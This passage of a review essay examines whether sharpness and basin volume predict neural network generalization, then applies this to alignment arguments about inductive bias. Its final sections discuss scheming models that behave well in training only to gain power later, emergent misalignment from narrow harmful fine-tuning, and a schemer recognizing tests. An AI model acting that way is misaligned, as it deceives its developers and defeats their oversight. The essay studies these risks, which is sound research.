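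In a rectifier network, however, G has no inverse, because a step along a rescaling direction changes no prediction and so has zero length. Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries and add a small constant before dividing. They acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant, but report that it tracks generalization better than the ordinary trace in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

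A fully invariant measure can also fail to distinguish minima that generalize well from those that generalize poorly. With squared error and a perfect fit, the Fisher matrix on the training inputs equals the Hessian, so their ratio is 1 at every such minimum, in every direction that affects the training outputs. Ahmed and colleagues use cross-entropy, where the two matrices can differ.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, discard the overall scale of the curvature and keep only its distribution. They divide the Hessian eigenvalues of one layer by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities, and compute

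Rényi sharpness = −[1/(1 − α)] × log Σ pᵢ^α

where pᵢ is an eigenvalue's share of the total and α is a positive number other than 1. The value is high when a few directions hold most of the curvature. With α = 0.5 and natural logarithms, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give −0.18, while 10 and 10 give −0.69. So do 100 and 100, which makes this a measure of unevenness more than of sharpness in the usual sense.

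| Measure | Unchanged by | Can still change with |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness | Rescaling layers or single units | Rotating query and key matrices |
| Relative flatness, last layer | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling single units |
| Quotient flatness | Every symmetry that one has merged | The choice of metric |
| Fisher-based sharpness, exact form | Smooth changes of coordinates | The fit to the data, through G |
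| Rényi sharpness, one layer | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling single units |

### Large tests and the role of the data

A sharpness measure that rescaling cannot change avoids one known source of error, but it may still fail to predict test error. In 2023, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* made the first broad check on modern networks, comparing adaptive sharpness with test error in three collections of trained models. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher error, −1 if it always has the lower error, and about 0 if there is no pattern.

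The first collection held 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with different regularization settings. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. The second held 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not predict which were most accurate, and the flatter models did consistently worse on sketches and other test sets that differed from the training data. This may be because higher learning rates gave flatter models but also moved them further from the pretrained features, which work better on unfamiliar images.

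The third collection held 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task and differing only in their random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test data. On one set of deliberately misleading sentences, error ranged from 45% to 95%, yet no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

Many of the ImageNet models had not fitted their training data completely, so they were not at minima. Another experiment therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the sharpness measure corrected for the scale of the outputs. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without that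 correction.

A small model shows why no single measure may work everywhere. A diagonal linear network predicts a weighted sum of its inputs in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With simplified inputs, one invariant measure, which averages the rise in loss over random perturbations, equals the sum of the absolute coefficients. Its worst-case counterpart equals the largest absolute coefficient. For the coefficient lists (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½), the average measure is 1 and 2, while the worst-case measure is 1 and ½, so they rank the lists in opposite orders. If only a few inputs matter, the average measure is lower for the better predictor, and if all of them matter about equally, the worst-case measure is. With Kwon and colleagues' weighting, the average measure instead equals the sum of squared coefficients, which is 1 for both lists. When 200 such networks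 learned a task in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the sum of absolute coefficients had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, but choosing that measure in advance would have required knowing the structure of the data.

Sharpness can also reflect the difficulty of the task. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two classes of points lying on concentric circles, using 100 random starts for each distance between the circles. As the circles moved closer together, κ rose, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. Randomly relabelling points raised κ by orders of magnitude more and usually lowered test accuracy. High sharpness can therefore mean either memorization or a correct boundary that passes close to the data. The experiment changed the data along with the networks, so it does not refute the claim that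 flatter solutions to one fixed problem generalize better.

### Correlations that depend on the training recipe

*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) supports that narrower claim. Its experiments trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and variants of Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each layer's weights as a matrix instead of one by one. With tuned settings, a fixed learning rate and 64 runs per optimizer, the Pearson correlation between raw sharpness and the generalization gap was 0.27 to 0.49 within each optimizer. For adaptive sharpness it was 0.45 to 0.69, so correcting for the size of the weights helped. Adaptive sharpness still accounted for only about 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap.

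The pattern did not hold across optimizers. With a fixed learning rate, Adam's solutions had more than twice the adaptive sharpness of those from one Muon variant (0.0193 against 0.0082) but a smaller average gap (4 percentage points against 7). When the learning rate decayed to zero, as it usually does in practice, every optimizer became more accurate and the correlation disappeared. The gap then varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so sharpness had little variation to predict. The same Muon variant had the sharpest solutions on average and the best validation accuracy, 94% against 92% for SGD and Adam.

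Zhang and colleagues report stronger and more consistent correlations for Rényi sharpness. They trained residual networks and a small vision transformer on three image datasets, varying the learning rate, the optimizer and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Rényi sharpness tracked the gap between training and test loss better than adaptive sharpness, the Hessian trace and several other measures. But they plotted results for the value of α that gave the highest correlation, which favours a measure with an adjustable setting like α. They also searched over 13 perturbation sizes for adaptive sharpness. A rule based on the shape of the eigenvalue distribution agreed with the best α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, which makes the choice less arbitrary, but a fair test would fix α before looking at the gaps.

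### What happens when training targets sharpness

Correlations cannot show whether flatness improves generalization, so methods that act on sharpness directly are of particular interest. The best known is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights for which nearby weights also have low loss, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

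SAM often improves accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a 56-layer residual network from 72.6% to 74.9% and that of a wider network from 81.5% to 83.6%. Their variant, which penalizes an approximation of Rényi sharpness, reached 75.7% and 83.7% on the same networks.

If these gains came from lower curvature, Eigen-SAM should do better still, because it modifies SAM to act more strongly on the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In the same comparison, it reached 74.8% and 82.8%, no better than SAM on the first network and slightly worse on the second. Wen and colleagues proved in 2023 that flatness implies generalization in some settings, but they also showed that in others, some of the flattest models generalize badly. In settings where that can happen, low sharpness alone cannot explain why SAM succeeds.

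SAM does not always produce flatter networks, either. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. For each of ten random seeds, they gave every method the same starting weights and data order. Besides κ, they computed the Fisher–Rao norm, an invariant measure that combines the size of the weights with the sensitivity of the loss to them. The table shows averages for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

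| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

By both measures, the regularized network was sharper than its unregularized partner in all ten pairs. The most accurate networks were also the sharpest, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that flatness helps. Weight decay increased sharpness without improving accuracy, so greater sharpness did not guarantee higher accuracy either. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

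Differences in confidence may explain part of the rise. An unregularized network can keep lowering its training loss by making its predictions more extreme, which reduces κ without changing any predicted label. Augmentation and SAM limit this. On test data, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.186 without regularization and 0.014 with both methods. Mason-Williams and colleagues' measures do not correct for the scale of the outputs. On TinyImageNet, the networks trained with augmentation reached only about 70% training accuracy, so their sharpness was not measured at a minimum of the training loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps among unregularized networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

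The most direct evidence that flatness is necessary comes from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training set and only much later begins to do well on new data. In *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not* (2025), Han and colleagues tested whether grokking networks need flatness by adding a term to the training objective that kept κ from falling. The networks then had trouble generalizing beyond the training set.

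However, the term used an upper bound on κ, which is easier to compute:

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − Σ pₖ²)

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Opazo points out that adding the same vector to every row of W changes neither the probabilities nor κ itself, but can make this bound arbitrarily large. Opazo took 45 trained networks, made an equivalent copy of each with a bound 100 times as large, and gave both one training step that included the term. The predictions diverged in every pair. They did not diverge in the cases where Opazo tested the exact κ instead. The shift was deliberately extreme, but in five ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the bound was initially only 10% to 12% above the lowest value that such shifts allow, and weight decay reduced the excess.

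Longer runs raise a more serious problem for the causal claim. In five such runs on CIFAR-10, the term lowered test accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and the networks recovered after Opazo removed it and changed the optimizer settings. If networks needed flatness specifically to get beyond memorization, they should have fitted their training data and still done badly on the test set. No run did both. Three memorized the training data but did not fall the required ten points behind on test accuracy, and two fell that far behind without memorizing. The term may therefore have hindered learning in general. Results on modular addition, a standard grokking task, were inconclusive, so whether generalization requires a low κ remains open.

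## What flatness can and cannot say in alignment arguments about inductive bias

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, want to know which solutions training favours. Models with different goals could behave equally well during training, in which case the training data cannot determine which one results and inductive bias has to. An argument from the loss surface to a model's goals would need four steps:

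1. Many functions fit the training data, and they behave differently elsewhere.
2. Training favours functions that occupy more volume in weight space, or that lie in flatter regions.
3. Those functions are simpler.
4. Models with a certain kind of goal are simpler than the alternatives, or less simple, so training is more or less likely to produce them.

The most discussed application is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can gain power later. The best-known arguments about it rely on counting and simplicity. They hardly use flatness, though the experiments they cite involve volume.

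### Counting and simplicity, for and against scheming

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) applies this to three kinds of model that perform perfectly in training. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has a pointer to whatever its developers want. The third is deceptive. It has an unrelated long-term goal and performs well so that training will not change it. Almost any long-term goal would work for the deceptive model, so there are many more models of that kind than of the other two.

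Hubinger then restates the argument in terms of simplicity, meaning the length of the code needed for the model's algorithm. All three models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in the goal. A more complicated intended goal takes more code to specify, while the code for the simplest deceptive goal stays short. Favoring speed counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that it should behave well.

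None of this refers to curvature. Hubinger connects it to real networks through an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, which he takes to show that a Gaussian prior on the weights explains most of the inductive bias of deep learning. That is a claim about volume under the initialization distribution. Hubinger leans only slightly towards this picture, and he gives a separate argument for expecting deception in which the path of training matters.

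Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is more doubtful about counting arguments. The strict version assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any individual model that earns high reward, which Carlsmith sees no good reason to believe. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the candidates, 100 steps could overcome those odds, and large training runs take far more. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count. Carlsmith takes a "hazy" version more seriously, which holds that many routes lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it.

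Carlsmith prefers to measure a goal's simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to encode it, and finds that schemers have only a small advantage on this measure. If a model already has 2⁵⁰ concepts, pointing to an average one takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal uses about 50 fewer parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it has a high prior probability. The same warning applies to the third step above, which is true by definition if "simple" just means "occupies a large volume". The step then gives no reason to think that a goal with a short description in English or code occupies a large volume.

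Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody about a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign sums to pairs. Nearly all the assignments that are correct on a training set of 992 problems are wrong on most other problems. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible solutions doesn't show which ones training will produce, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

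The parody works against an argument that counts every function equally. It doesn't refute one that counts weight settings, because some functions correspond to far more settings than others. In a later comment, Belrose accepts that one can define "lots of ways" precisely as a high measure of networks, and says that this would be an empirical claim.

Belrose and Pope also use inductive bias to argue against scheming. They argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Belrose attributes this preference to the distribution over functions that random initialization produces. The two sides therefore appeal to much the same prior, with Hubinger emphasizing its preference for short descriptions and Belrose its preference for slow variation. They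 disagree about how much probability the prior gives to schemers, but neither calculates it.

### Volume under a prior

Sharpness is a property of one point in weight space, but these arguments depend on the total volume of weight settings that compute the same function. Raw volume can't be used for comparison because it is infinite at every minimum of a rectifier network. Measuring volume with a probability distribution over the weights makes it finite.

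If the weights a and b in the two-weight network are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that both are positive and ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is about 1.3%. The weight pairs that meet these conditions form an endless strip, but its distant parts add almost nothing to this probability. At (10, 0.1), the probability density is about 5 × 10⁻²² times the density at (1, 1). Rescaled copies of the network don't distort the probability, because it already includes them.

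Changing coordinates makes no difference if one also converts the prior, as Smith and Le point out in their reply to Dinh and colleagues. Maurer (2025) likewise notes in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* that every minimum has the same volume as before relative to the converted prior.

The prior is still a choice. The chance that ab lies between 1.9 and 2.1 is about 0.36%, so this initialization makes an output near 1 3.7 times as likely as one near 2. If both weights have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio falls to about 1.7. An argument from volume therefore has to use the distribution that training starts from. For a fine-tuned language model, that means the pretrained weights rather than a bell curve around zero.

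Maurer connects volume to generalization through the Gibbs algorithm, an idealized form of training that draws weights with probability proportional to

prior density × exp(−β × training loss)

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the algorithm prefers low loss. If weights with the lowest possible training loss have a total prior probability p, then for n training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

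κ(training loss, true loss) ≤ [ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

Here κ is a relative entropy, which is close to the true loss when the training loss is zero and the true loss is small. With 10,000 examples, even a prior probability p of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, is enough to guarantee an error of roughly 1%. Such a probability is far too small to estimate by drawing random weights and checking them.

But p is the total prior volume of all the weights that fit the data, so the bound cannot rank one fitting function above another. That ranking comes from the Gibbs algorithm, which chooses between functions of equal training loss with probability proportional to their prior volumes. The second step of the alignment argument is exact for this algorithm, but for SGD it is a hypothesis to test.

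### Whether volume predicts what training finds

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, looked for solutions that training could find but doesn't. They added a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training reached 97.1% test accuracy and the altered training 28.2%, with 100% training accuracy in both cases. On a small two-dimensional problem, they found minima that generalize poorly close to every point they checked along SGD's path. Belrose and Pope cite this result to show that networks can represent functions that fail on new data.

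Huang and colleagues' explanation is basin volume. They defined a basin as the region around a minimum where the loss stays below 0.1, and measured its radius in 3,000 random directions. On the house numbers, the good basins were larger by a factor of at least 10 to the power of 10,000. In a network with 270,000 weights, about the size of the one they trained on CIFAR-10, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has about that many times the volume. Modest changes of scale in large layers can change the volume by a similar factor. Huang and colleagues normalized the weights before plotting sharpness, and they leave open how volume should be defined.

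Their evidence that training selects by volume is indirect. Thirteen optimizers, two of which did not use gradients, all trained a convolutional network that generalized far better than a linear model, which suggests that the loss surface matters more than the choice of optimizer. Another experiment used rings of red and blue points. The gap between the inner rings was so narrow that a circular boundary had to pass very close to many points. The networks picked out individual red points and kept the boundary away from the more numerous blue ones instead of learning the circle. This fits a preference for robust solutions, but it is some evidence against the claim that such solutions are simpler, since a circle is about as simple as a boundary can be.

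Mingard and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained networks many times on small image tasks and recorded how often each labelling of a set of test images came up. They then compared these frequencies with estimates of how likely each labelling would be if one drew random weights until they fitted the training data. Hubinger describes the two sets of probabilities as "pretty similar", with some differences. The match is evidence that SGD behaves somewhat like the Gibbs algorithm, at least in small classifiers. Carlsmith treats it as weak evidence that the path of training doesn't matter, but still guesses that it does. Agreement across many orders of magnitude can hide errors of a factor of ten or more for a particular function, and an argument about whether scheming is likely could depend on a factor of that size.

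Scherlis and Belrose applied such measurements to language models in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). They estimate the probability that weights drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution land in the neighbourhood around a trained network where its behaviour stays similar. In high dimensions, most of that neighbourhood's volume lies in the rare directions where it extends furthest. Random directions tend to miss these, so the method uses gradient information to find them. Networks that had overfitted occupied smaller neighbourhoods, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The negative logarithm of the volume, which Scherlis and Belrose interpret as the amount of information in the network, grew as language models trained. The method measures one neighbourhood at a time, so it leaves out equivalent weight settings elsewhere. It therefore measures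 only part of a function's volume, and that part depends on which of the equivalent settings training reached.

### The local learning coefficient

In 2022, basin volume became a topic on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, when Hebbar proposed in *Information Loss → Basin Flatness* that networks that discard information about their inputs lie in flatter basins. Each training example has a gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. Moving the weights in a direction at right angles to all these gradients leaves the training outputs unchanged, to a first approximation. If the network discards differences between examples, their gradients tend to become linearly dependent, so there are more such directions.

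The two-weight network has one training example, with gradient (b, a), which constrains one direction and leaves one free at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Rescaling cannot change the number of constrained directions, but that number does not distinguish a barely curved direction from a very steep one.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function, has a more general quantity. Near a minimum, consider the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum loss. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

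volume ≈ c × ε^λ

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, an ordinary curved direction adds ½ to λ, a direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of distance adds ¼, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. A Bayesian learner pays a penalty of about λ ln n for n training examples, so with enough data it prefers the lower coefficient among solutions that fit equally well.

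The strip of low loss in the two-weight network shows why rescaling leaves λ alone.

| Loss tolerance | Width of strip at (1, 1) | Width of strip at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.0020 |

At both points, a tolerance 100 times smaller makes the strip 10 times narrower, so λ is ½ all along the curve. The sevenfold difference in width affects only the constant c. More generally, no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters λ.

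Ignoring c is also the main weakness of λ. At a tolerance of 0.01, a solution with a coefficient of 5 has a hundred times as much volume as one with a coefficient of 6 if c is the same for both, but a value of c 1,000 times smaller would more than cancel that advantage. Because training uses finite data and stops at a finite loss, c can determine which solution has more volume. Estimates of λ can also differ between rescaled copies of a network, even though λ itself does not. The usual method takes noisy gradient steps near the trained solution, with a force that pulls the weights back towards it, and records the average rise in loss. The noise and the force both depend on the choice of coordinates.

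### Narrow and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training data is equally consistent with a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise normal. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) applies flatness to the question of why training doesn't find that narrower solution.

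They first showed that the narrow solution exists by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains. Compared with the narrow solution, the general one reached a lower loss on the harmful data, needed smaller changes to the model, and lost less performance when they added noise to it. On the face of it, training reached a flat solution rather than a sharp one, and the difference matters for alignment.

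Rescaling alone could in principle produce such a difference in robustness. Low-rank adapters, a common tool for fine-tuning, leave the original weights frozen and add the product of two small matrices, BA. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the model unchanged but makes it ten times as sensitive to noise of a fixed size in A. Making the noise proportional to the size of each matrix removes this problem but creates a milder one, because a solution that needs larger matrices then receives more noise, and robustness is no longer evidence independent of size. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also trained steering vectors, which are single vectors added to the model's internal signals. The comparison is cleaner for these because a steering vector has no second factor to compensate for a change in its length, and both solutions use the same frozen model and therefore the same coordinates.

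Even if the general solution is flatter in a sense that survives rescaling, flatness may not be why training finds it. It also has lower loss, which favours it under gradient descent regardless of flatness. The flatness hypothesis is about minima that fit about equally well, but the narrow solution was trained with a penalty, so it may not be a minimum of the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The study is better evidence that pretrained models are strongly biased towards the general solution than that flatness produces this bias.

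### From test error to goals

Most of the evidence on flatness comes from testing models on new data that resemble the training data. Alignment arguments are about what a model does when its situation changes, and a small generalization gap isn't enough to predict that.

Hubinger gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right. On new levels of the same kind, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, so both policies can have a generalization gap of zero. They behave differently only when the coin is somewhere else. Even a measure of sharpness that predicted the gap perfectly wouldn't show which policy the agent had learned. The BERT models are a similar example in language. They did equally well on ordinary sentences but very differently on misleading ones, and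 sharpness didn't predict the difference.

Volume could in principle be more informative, because it concerns which function training selects and not just how well that function scores. For the coin game, one would have to compare the volumes of weights that implement each policy under the initialization distribution, then show that training selects policies in that ratio. For scheming, one would first have to specify which functions count as schemers. Belrose and Pope doubt that this can be done in the way the counting argument needs, since they regard goals as descriptions of behaviour rather than separate components of a network.

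Changing the data was easier in the coin game. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out in a comment that placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the agent's behaviour. This works because an agent with the wrong goal reveals it on those levels. A schemer that recognized the test would collect the coin, so Carlsmith has more hope for such training before a model understands that it is in training than afterwards.
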